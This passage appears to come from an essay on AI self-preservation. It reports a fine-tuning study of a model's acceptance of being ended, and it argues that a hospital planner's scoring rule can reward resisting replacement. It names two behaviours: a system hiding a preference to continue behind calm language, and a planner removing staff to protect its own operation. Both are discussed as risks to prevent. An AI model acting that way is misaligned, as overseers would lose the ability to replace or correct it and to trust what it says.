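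Mao also fine-tuned a language model on 500 artificial texts expressing calm acceptance of an ending. The model's writing changed in the intended direction on all five of Mao's measures, but these measure language rather than decisions. Mao acknowledges that a system could learn to sound calm about its replacement while keeping a hidden preference to continue, which would become more dangerous as the system became more capable.

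The objection is weaker against measures that don't depend on words. If the planner has no authority over the trial's staff, it can't take them off the trial in the name of operational integrity. A causal diagram can also show whether the score gives the planner a reason to control "operational integrity", as it can for anything else.

The authority can often remove that reason by changing how it measures the service. Suppose the planner loses a point for each day it is offline. It would then lose 365 points a year if it were permanently replaced, far more than the 100 it earns by treating patients on time. If it instead loses a point for each day the wards have no plan, a replacement that leaves them without one for two days loses it only 2 points. Both rules give the wards the same protection, but the second also allows a rival product or a team of bed managers to provide it.
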